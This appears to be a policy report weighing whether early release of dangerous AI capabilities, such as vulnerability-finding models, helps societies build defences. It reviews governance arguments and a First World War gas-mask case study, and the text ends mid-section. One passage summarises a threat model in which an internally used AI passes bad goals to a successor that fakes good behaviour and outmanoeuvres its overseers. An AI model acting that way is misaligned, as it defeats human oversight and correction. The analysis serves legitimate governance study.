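# Early release of dangerous AI capabilities: whether it lets societies build defences in time, and what past technologies show

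## What defensive adaptation means and how an early release could bring it about

Defensive adaptation means the changes people make outside a dangerous technology, such as detection, laws, repairs, new habits and stockpiles, to reduce the harm it does once it has spread. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether releasing dangerous AI capabilities early, while they are still narrow or weak, leads to these changes before stronger systems arrive.

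In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic decided to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can abuse) and write exploits (code that abuses them). By the company's account, it did both better than all but the most skilled humans. Publishing the model would have let all software makers look for flaws in their products, but criminals could have used it to look for the same flaws. Withholding it would have kept it from criminals until someone else built an equivalent, but most of the flaws would have remained unless Anthropic's staff reported them one by one. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon to less careful actors. On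 6 October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. Later that month there was a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise.

### Reducing harm once a capability has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Adaptation therefore treats what AI can do and who has it as fixed, and reduces harm by changing other things. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions, which limits warming, and building flood defences, which reduces the damage from the warming that still happens.

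Bernardi and colleagues place their measures along a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or limiting who can use it, acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its consequences.

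Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient) to steal files from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. The threat of prosecution can also help avoid the attack by deterring the criminal. If the emails arrive, training and warning tools defend the company by making staff less likely to give the criminal access. If the theft succeeds, false documents that the company planted among the real ones can remedy some of the damage by misleading the buyer. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work.

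Bernardi and colleagues define resilience, a related term, as a society's capacity to adapt, meaning its ability to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, finding and assessing responses, putting them in place and measuring their effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment mandated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines resilience more broadly, as the ability of a society's systems to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt to it. For a biological attack, resisting could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, absorbing could mean contact tracing and quarantine, and recovering could mean drawing on stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. "Adapt" has a narrower meaning in this list. It means changing a system so that the next shock does less damage, as stronger international rules on biosecurity might.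 Defensive adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense includes all four kinds of measures.

Researchers have begun to look for ways to measure this. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sorts indicators into vulnerability (conditions that predispose a society to harm), coping capacity (resources for responding just after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that durably change how safe the society is). Bengio and colleagues find that some defensive measures, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but that there is little concrete evidence on how effective most of them are against AI risks. So a government that adopts a defence after an early release may not have reduced any harm.

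### The kinds of release

Releasing a model is a decision about how a capability spreads, so by this definition it is not itself adaptation. People who argue for early release claim that a change at the second step of the chain leads to useful changes at later steps. How plausible this is depends on the kind of release.

A developer that withholds a model lets nobody outside use it. In a defender-first release, the developer gives selected defenders the capability for a time before anyone else can have it. Staged release is a wider category, in which the developer starts with weaker versions or a few users and then widens access in steps. Public release lets anyone use the model, often on servers controlled by the developer, which can then watch for abuse, add filters and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, and anyone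 can download, run and modify them. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights and that malicious users can remove the safeguards.

A limited release can also become an open one by accident. Bernardi and colleagues cite Meta's Llama model, which leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

By mid-2026, limited release had become the usual choice for models that are good at hacking, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the leading laboratories were converging on selective access. They still disagreed about how selective to be. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's case for broader distribution under graduated safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses the term "differential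 access" for shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It proposes open access and active promotion for lower-risk capabilities, and controlled distribution for medium-risk ones.

### The adaptation buffer and why it closes

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer begins when people know that a dangerous capability exists, or can clearly foresee it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

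It closes because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with two functions. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, and a training run with those operations yields a model of performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

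Better chips raise f_h over time and better algorithms raise f_a. The same money therefore buys more performance each year, and the same performance costs less.

The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates halve the cost of a fixed result about every six and a half months, or cut it roughly 160-fold in four years. Actual prices fell slightly more. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There was less evidence for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

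The same improvements help the richest developers, whose larger budgets now buy performance that nobody had before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few large developers and reach others later. Defenders have a buffer only because of this lag. Because others eventually catch up, controls on a fixed capability weaken over time. A government can monitor frontier models, the most capable at a given time, by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from building a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner concludes that indefinite non-proliferation, the attempt to keep such a capability from ever spreading, is the wrong goal.

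A buffer closes gradually as costs fall, but it can also close suddenly. Thieves could steal a model's weights and publish them, or, as Toner concedes, a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

An early public release also deliberately ends the buffer, because once everyone has the capability, defenders have no head start against it. The release can only help them against the next version. Seeing a weak system makes a stronger one easier to foresee, so the next buffer opens sooner. A defender-first release, by contrast, is meant to let defenders use the existing buffer before it closes.

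### How an early release could help

The simplest benefit of early release is information. People who see a capability at work can understand more accurately how it would cause harm, and they can start preparing sooner. Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, which invested in hardening infrastructure because it expected AI that detects vulnerabilities to spread. But DARPA acted on a forecast, which weakens the example as an argument for release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that sounding the alarm helps only if defenders were unaware of the problem. News of a weakness is therefore valuable when a system has many hidden ones, but a warning about a technology's single obvious misuse is redundant.

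Sometimes defenders can use the capability themselves. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's developer, who can then issue a patch to fix them. How often this holds depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an advance helps attackers compared with defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe cite nuclear engineering as a field where it does not hold, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help someone build a bunker. Even in software, defenders need more than access to a tool. The Lawfare article objected that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most.

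Release can also create pressure to act. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the Bernardi framework, uses cars as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles, complaints about car safety peaked in 1965, and from around 1970 deaths fell even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. This sequence suggests public anger helped, though it came after decades of deaths. Smoking is an even less encouraging precedent. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act even after people widely understood the damage.

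Finally, an early release lets defenders practise on harms that a society can survive. This is part of the reasoning behind iterative deployment, in which a developer releases each improvement to the public soon after making it, so that no single step is large. The cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe depends on experience, because nobody can measure how well a response works until it has been tested, and a weak system provides small tests. The reasoning fails for permanent harms, and Bernardi and colleagues worry about paths to harm that do irreversible damage if they go unchecked even for a while.

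### How an early release could hurt

An early release also helps attackers, some more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A capable intelligence service may already have the knowledge, and a complete novice may be unable to use it. Ready-made code widens the zone by letting people with very little expertise carry out an attack.

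The damage then depends on how quickly defenders can close the gap. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with physical locks. A 2003 paper showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and its author could offer no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand wherever such systems existed. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it tends to exploit social habits that are useful and hard to change. In one case they cite, criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone.

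Release may also speed up development. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publishing research often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply. Other developers can also build on a model whose weights are open. If a release gives defenders an extra year to prepare but also brings the stronger version forward by a year, they are no better off.

The third drawback, reduced alarm, is harder to observe. A weak early version does little damage, so people who have watched it may discount warnings about its successor. Regulators can make a similar mistake. They commonly judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each look acceptable by that test while the total risk rises substantially. Advocates of early release expect it to alert people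 to the danger, but it could equally get them used to it, and finding out which happens requires looking at cases.

### Five questions for judging a release

Defences often appear after a dangerous technology does, but that alone is poor evidence that releasing the technology early was wise. Five questions help separate the effect of a release from what would have happened anyway.

1. What did someone release, and to whom? A paper, a working tool and a set of model weights help different people.
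2. What did defenders do that they would not have done otherwise? Measures already under way do not count in the release's favour.
3. How long did the defences take, compared with the time before a stronger version arrived? A defence that works but comes late protects nobody in the interval.
4. Who was harmed in the meantime? The victims of an early version are often not the people whom the later defences protect.
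5. Would the capability have spread anyway, and how soon? If attackers were about to have it regardless, the release did less harm, and if defenders were about to learn of it regardless, it did less good.

On the fifth question, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a release does less harm if attackers would have discovered the same thing on their own. They reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published it, because every group can say the same. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is for researchers deciding whether to publish; a historian working out what a past release changed still has to consider whether a rival was about to publish.

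## The arguments for and against releasing dangerous capabilities early

People in this dispute disagree about which danger is most serious, how long release can be delayed, and what governments and companies would do with the time. Few of them want to release everything at once or withhold everything permanently.

### Gradual public release

OpenAI is the company most closely associated with iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive work as well as a person. OpenAI said this would give people and institutions time to understand and regulate the technology while the stakes are still relatively low.

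OpenAI set out its reasoning more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). If AGI arrives in one sudden jump, a developer can only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI took this approach when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from how people use it. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks become unacceptable, however, the company may limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model helped to develop.

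Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that this statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard would hold back few capabilities, because much of the evidence of harm appears only once many people have access. The argument for releasing in small steps also depends on the steps coming slowly enough for a society to adapt, and a company that improves its models quickly and releases each one promptly may leave little time between releases.

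Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different argument against withholding information in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which considers whether a team that tests AI systems should publish what it learns about agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps). Companies were then spending billions on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, an "overhang" of easy improvements not yet made would build up. Once investment rose, developers would make these improvements quickly and capabilities would jump. He argued that making some of them earlier would leave fewer for later, so faster progress now would lead to slower progress when systems are more dangerous.

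Christiano put rough numbers on this. If work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, he guessed that slower progress later would give back about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study failures close to the ones they fear, and governments respond mainly to what systems can already do. Let r be the part of a day recovered and v the value of a later day relative to a present one. The net gain, in present days, is

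rv − 1.

In the central case, with r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain is zero. Powerful AI arrives half a day sooner, but people have half a day more in the period when preparation is most useful. With the same v, the ends of his range for r give gains of −1 and +0.8.

Given these numbers, Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a way to improve safety. He was much more confident in the value of publishing information on capabilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. His argument therefore supports publishing test results more than releasing a dangerous model.

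The half day may also never be recovered. An early success can attract money and researchers that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and progress may then continue from a higher level without slowing. Christiano knew of this objection and thought the previous ten years of AI were fairly strong evidence against it, but he admitted that the question was not straightforward. His estimate also applies only to neglected areas. If every part of AI advances by a day, powerful AI arrives a full day sooner and no time is recovered. For more and better chips, he put the recovery well below zero. Anyone who defends a release by pointing to an overhang has to show that the release uses up neglected improvements and doesn't mainly teach competitors how to make new ones.

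### The gap between internal and public models

A developer can still use a model while delaying its public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the blog AI Futures Notes from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from this point. Its author is mainly concerned with a takeover, either by an AI system whose goals no human shares or by a small group of people who control an AI system.

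One argument against delaying public release is that safety checks just before release come too late. The company first uses a model internally to do AI research and build a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals and does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to the successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, and competition will push the company to release it anyway. Delay also keeps outsiders from seeing what AI can do, concentrates AI's power in one company, and deprives outside safety researchers of a better model to study and use. On this view, developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

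The post's main example is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The company began using the model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The author tentatively thought an early public release would have been better, because a model that capable posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. The author also thought that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits.

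The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. The effect is less clear over the following one to five years, and in the long term the author thinks delay is likely, though not certain, to make misuse worse. Keeping public models permanently well behind internal ones might be the best protection in the nearer term, because defenders would always have the stronger tools. But this would be expensive and require discipline, and society would be less prepared if public models later improved suddenly.

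The author calls faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs. Both make powerful AI arrive sooner and narrow the leading developer's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, and suggests that safeguards against using the model for frontier AI research could reduce it.

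But a company can also narrow the gap by slowing what it builds and uses internally, without giving attackers anything. A reader's comment on the post made this point, and the post's recommendation allows for it. The case for public release is strongest if such a slowdown is unrealistic. The case also assumes that the public will respond usefully if it sees the frontier. The post supports this with *AI 2027*, in which secrecy contributes to a failure to act, but a fictional scenario can only illustrate the claim.

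### Short delays for building defences

Toner, who described the adaptation buffer, is concerned with misuse by people and favours limited delays. Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most capable models at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, that stays equally dangerous as it gets cheaper. Export controls on chips can help with a frontier target, because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. They cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, and a couple of years after a capability first appears, even a good gaming computer may be enough to run a model that has it.

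Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium to build, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

Toner worries about misuse that requires a fixed level of capability, so she concludes that governments should treat any delay as temporary and use it to build defences. She supports keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag by months or years. In that time, governments could help utilities rework their security, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks and invest in broad-spectrum antivirals. She offers these as illustrations rather than expert recommendations. Better forecasts, such as those from company trials of how much models help people make biological weapons, also give governments more time to prepare by letting them start sooner.

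Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument. Societies have long experience with malicious people getting new tools, but none with machines more capable than humans, and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work there. So her argument and the AI Futures post may both be right about the danger each addresses. Delaying a release could protect hospitals from criminals but also leave the public ignorant of what a company is doing internally. The two concerns conflict in practice because a developer has to make one release decision for each model.

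The obvious weakness of a buffer is that it may be too short. Toner accepts that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could be extremely difficult, and that several new threats could arrive at once. If a defence takes ten years to put in place and the capability spreads in two, people will be exposed for eight years even if they use the buffer perfectly.

### Keeping capabilities from spreading

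In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, expect defences to lag behind attacks for the worst kinds of misuse. They argue that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen can multiply while scientists are still looking for a cure, and many existing viruses have no cure.

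Critical infrastructure is prone to "patch lag". Operators leave software unrepaired for years or even decades because the system cannot stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. An attacker has to find only one flaw that the operator overlooked. Software that is updated often, such as the Chrome browser, has this problem much less.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive from these premises a rule for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. If a technology favours defenders, people should spread it widely. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, unrestricted release is debatable. If it favours attackers and the harm can scale up to a catastrophe, governments should limit access. For AI, they propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and requiring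 safeguards against misuse. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They do not propose trying to keep weights from rival superpowers, which they think would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers.

Even a necessary restriction can be unenforceable. Toner, who wrote partly in response to this paper, agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects indefinite restriction because falling costs would make it increasingly invasive and less effective.

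How strongly the rule supports withholding a model also depends on the capability. It strongly supports withholding a model that can design pathogens, but gives much less reason to withhold one that can only find flaws in web browsers. A model like Mythos is hard to classify because the same skill finds flaws in browsers, whose makers can fix them quickly, and in power stations, whose operators often cannot.

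### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the more "extraordinary" a government measure is, the stronger the justification it needs. In their account, a measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

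Kapoor and Narayanan describe non-proliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, a small number of firms or steps that every use of a technology depends on. Enriched uranium provided one for nuclear weapons. They see no physical equivalent in AI, where the core techniques are widely known, and they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. To restrict capabilities for longer, a government would have to license models and limit open weights, and it might face pressure to do the same with every later technology. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on restriction would have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund measures that work wherever an attack comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewarding experts who report flaws in the software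 of schools and hospitals.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. For years such tools have searched at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders put them to better use than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions are painless. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites.

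Kapoor and Narayanan's own earlier work raises a problem for this position. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that technologies change the economy slowly because organisations take years or decades to change how they work. Electric generators, for instance, were in use for nearly 40 years before their effect showed in productivity statistics. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip this process, but a hospital adopting a new defence cannot. Slow diffusion, which they find reassuring about jobs, could therefore leave defenders behind attackers.

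Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has underinvested in resilience, which they blame on its difficulty with ordinary policymaking. Their essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary measures because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not anticipate. If he is right, a government cannot always prepare for a specific threat. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, so in practice their position is close to Toner's.

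### Making release depend on resilience

Another group of proposals concerns open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw if defences turn out to be inadequate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge a release by four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what rules people will use the model
- the threat sources, meaning who might misuse it and what might go wrong by accident
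- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without its safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb, so the same model can be safe to release in one society or year and unsafe in another. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for deciding when a release is unacceptable and ask developers to make an overall judgement.

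The threshold is stricter for open weights than for a model on the developer's own servers, because developers have to consider the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by training the model further. That group could then publish its version for people who lack the skills to make one. For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first. The company then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

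Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose similar tiers, in which models that have been shown to be safer are released more openly. Only credentialed researchers could download the weights of some frontier models, much as the UK Biobank limits access to its medical data. They also want governments to invest in preparedness at the same time, and accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier.

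These proposals reverse the usual argument for early release. OpenAI expects a release to help society prepare, whereas Tse and colleagues want enough resilience in place before a model's weights are released. They think open weights can strengthen resilience, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, but they say this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than the release helps attackers.

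The test is hard to apply because attackers anywhere can download published weights and use them against the country with the most vulnerable hospitals or banks. A threshold based on the developer's own country may therefore be too generous. A developer also cannot be sure how resilient a society is, because there is little evidence on most defences. One developer's caution also does not bind the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 for a potentially high risk of helping with weapons such as biological ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek had meanwhile published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though such benchmarks do not measure weapons risk directly.

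### Factual claims that past cases can test

People disagree partly about which danger to prioritise, and past technologies cannot show how a misaligned AI would behave. But several of the positions also depend on claims about how people and institutions respond to a new danger, and history offers some evidence on those claims.

OpenAI and the AI Futures post both assume that people who see an early version of a technology will prepare for a later one. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of American policymaking gives reason to doubt this. A past case supports the assumption if defenders acted because of the early version and before it did serious damage. If they waited for the damage, the early version helped them prepare only because it harmed people.

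The value of a delay depends on how long a restriction keeps a capability from spreading and how long a defence takes to reach the people who need it. If restrictions last months and repairs take weeks, Toner's strategy can work. If repairs take decades, a short delay achieves little and Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger reason to seek lasting restrictions, although needing them would not make them easier to enforce. Both times can differ widely between technologies, for example between a browser and a power station.

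OpenAI's continuous view also holds only if defences built against a weaker version of a capability still work against a stronger one. If they don't, practice on weak systems could give people false confidence.

Past cases are a weaker test of Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later. Historians can often establish when a defence appeared and sometimes trace it to a particular attack or publication, but they cannot observe how quickly the technology would have advanced if its developers had waited.

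## Poison gas and gas masks, 1915 to 1918

The German army used increasingly strong gases in the First World War, releasing chlorine in April 1915, phosgene against British troops in December 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917. The use of chlorine had some of the effects that advocates of early release hope for, although nobody released it to help defenders prepare. Armies that survived it made masks, built factories and set up training schemes, and each new gas put these to a harder test.

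### The warnings before Ypres

Both sides used irritant gases before chlorine. French soldiers fired tear gas grenades from August 1914, but the Germans did not notice. German gunners fired irritant shells at British troops in October, and on 31 January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians near Bolimów, west of Warsaw, where the chemical froze. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, these failures led the Germans to look for better ways to deliver gas. The armies they had attacked did not respond by issuing masks.

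The Allies also had a more direct warning. The British knew for several days that the Germans were preparing a gas attack near the Belgian town of Ypres, but assumed it would fail. The memoir of Auld, a British gas officer, describes scepticism about the first rumours. On 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian soldiers who had no protection. Many fled, leaving a gap of about seven kilometres in the line.

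Defenders had time to adapt before the gas attack at Ypres, but they wasted it. The earlier gases had done too little damage to alarm anyone, which counts against the idea that a weak first version of a technology will alert people to a stronger one.

### Chlorine: from wet cloths to a hood in eleven weeks

The response was quick once chlorine had caused serious harm. Commanders told soldiers to hold wet cloths over their mouths. Divisions then began making their own pads, sending officers to Paris for material and paying local women to sew. The first pads reached British trenches on the evening of 24 April, two days after the chlorine attack.

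British soldiers began receiving a standard pad within a month, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Small box respirator*. Army doctors wanted at least 20 minutes of protection, but lung and eye irritation disabled men wearing the pad within five. In a report of June 1915, described in The National Archives' *Seeking protection gas warfare 1915*, the doctors set five requirements for a mask. The pad met one of them, because it was simple enough for unskilled workers to make cheaply in large numbers. It failed the other four, which were to protect the lungs, protect the eyes, be easy to put on quickly, and interfere little with fighting.

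The army was already replacing it with a flannel hood soaked in chemicals. The Australian War Memorial's *'Hypo' helmet respirator* dates the hood's introduction to May 1915. The army issued 2.5 million in June, and by 6 July, eleven weeks after the attack at Ypres, every British soldier had one. In early tests, men wore the hood in gas for three hours and could run a quarter of a mile in it.

The British army could move this fast because it was the only customer, could choose one design for everybody, and could order every soldier to carry a mask rather than persuade each one to buy it. It could also move skilled people to where it needed them. Jones's *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas* describes how Harrison, who had exposed fake medicines for the British Medical Association, understated his age to join the infantry in May 1915. By July he had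 transferred to the engineers, who had formed a corps of chemists.

Training soldiers to use masks mattered as much as producing them. In August 1915 the French chief of staff ordered regiments to gather officers and men in small groups in their rest areas, where medical officers would explain how to use the equipment. The French medical service developed masks and helped train the people who taught soldiers to use them, according to *Franco-British responses to chemical warfare 1915–8* (2021), a comparison of the two armies.

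A mask could still fail in use. When the British released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, some of it drifted back over their own troops. Rain washed chemicals out of the soldiers' gas hoods and into their eyes, and many men who struggled to breathe took their hoods off.

### Phosgene and the small box respirator

Phosgene was deadlier than chlorine and harder to notice, and its victims often seemed well at first. This time the British expected the Germans to use the gas and prepared by issuing the P helmet, a hood with a new chemical treatment. According to 1914-1918-online, the helmet reached troops at Ypres in time for the first German phosgene attack there, on 19 December 1915.

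The P helmet gave only partial protection. Its replacement, the PH helmet, used an additional chemical that Russians had suggested. Roads to the Great War's *The PH Helmet Respirator* (2016) dates the new model to October 1915 and its common use by all British troops in France to July 1916. A partial defence was therefore ready before the first attack, but a better one took about seven months after it to reach most soldiers. Wikipedia's *PH helmet* gives production totals of about 9 million P helmets and 14 million PH helmets.

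A dense enough gas cloud could overwhelm even the PH helmet. This happened at Hulluch in northern France in April 1916, when a mixture of chlorine and phosgene caused 1,260 gas casualties in the 16th (Irish) Division. Rumours blamed the soldiers' discipline, but *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch*, on the Royal Irish regimental history site, describes this as unfair. Men with the newer small box respirator fared better, and the army sped up its production.

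The small box respirator connected a face mask by a tube to a separate filter. Some men already had it at Hulluch, but it became standard issue for British troops only from the summer of 1916. Canadian troops first received it in late November, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*. All British soldiers had it by January 1917, thirteen months after the first phosgene attack on them. It was more complicated than the flannel hoods soldiers had in the meantime, which probably explains part of the delay.

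The new mask seems to have influenced German tactics. After it became standard issue, the Germans made no more cloud attacks on British troops, though they continued to use clouds against the French for almost another year. *Franco-British responses to chemical warfare* suggests that they may have thought French masks were weaker. The small box respirator also stopped Blue Cross, a group of irritants the Germans introduced in 1917. A good filter could therefore work against a new gas, provided the gas harmed soldiers when they breathed it in.

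But soldiers fought less well in masks, because they became tired, clumsy and slow to communicate. Both sides used gas to force the enemy to wear masks for hours.

### Late masks in the Russian army

On 31 May 1915, more than five weeks after Ypres, the Germans released chlorine near Bolimów against Russian troops who were still unprepared. Estimates of the dead range from just over 1,000 to several thousand. Roads to the Great War's *Who Suffered the Most from Gas Warfare?* (2018) puts deaths above 6,000. Vladimir Ipatieff, a chemist who led Russia's wartime work on gas, wrote that the attack poisoned 7,000 to 8,000 men in one night and killed most of them.

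The Germans made at least ten cylinder attacks on the Russians over the next eighteen months, and heavy losses continued. Russian factories did produce a mask, the Zelinsky-Kummant helmet, which soldiers received during 1916, about a year after the first hoods reached British troops. Roads to the Great War therefore goes a little too far in claiming that Russia never mastered systematic defence.

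Russia had ideas for gas protection, one of which the British borrowed for the PH helmet, but it had trouble making and delivering masks. Its industry was weaker, its transport was unreliable, and a corrupt and incompetent bureaucracy delayed production. Poor discipline during attacks then made the shortage worse. Russia also had a central command and a single customer for masks, so those alone cannot explain the speed of the British response. The authority in charge also needed factories, transport and officers who could train the troops.

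### Mustard gas and the limits of the mask

Chlorine was relatively easy to defend against. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, later argued that the Germans had made almost every possible mistake in their first attacks by choosing such a gas, using too little of it on narrow fronts and failing to follow up their success.

The Allies had a harder introduction to mustard gas than to earlier gases because the Germans waited until they had a vast stock before using it. They first used it near Ypres on 12 July 1917 and fired over a million shells in the first ten days. In three weeks, the shelling caused 14,276 British casualties and nearly 500 deaths.

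Mustard gas burned the skin and eyes as well as damaging the lungs, so a soldier could wear a mask correctly and still suffer disabling injuries. *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas* (Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, 1920) described 67 of the earliest patients, who reached a British hospital in late July 1917. Of these, 53 had used gas helmets.

Besides injuring the skin, mustard gas defeated the drill for putting on and removing masks, because it had a faint smell, took hours to cause symptoms and could remain on the ground for days. C. G. Douglas, a British medical officer, studied 384 casualties from two nights of shelling in March 1918. Over 43% thought the gas had poisoned them after the bombardment, and a similar share admitted that they had not worn a mask at all once it ended. Nearly 15% had not worn one during it either. Some had practical reasons for removing their masks, such as a telephonist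 who had to speak and a doctor who had to treat the wounded. Douglas cautioned that the delayed symptoms could mislead men about when they had inhaled the gas.

American soldiers made similar mistakes. In one investigation, reprinted in *Circulars, Bulletins, and Reports from the C. S. O*, some casualties said they had removed their masks after seeing their officers without them. Others had taken them off in dugouts they wrongly believed were safe.

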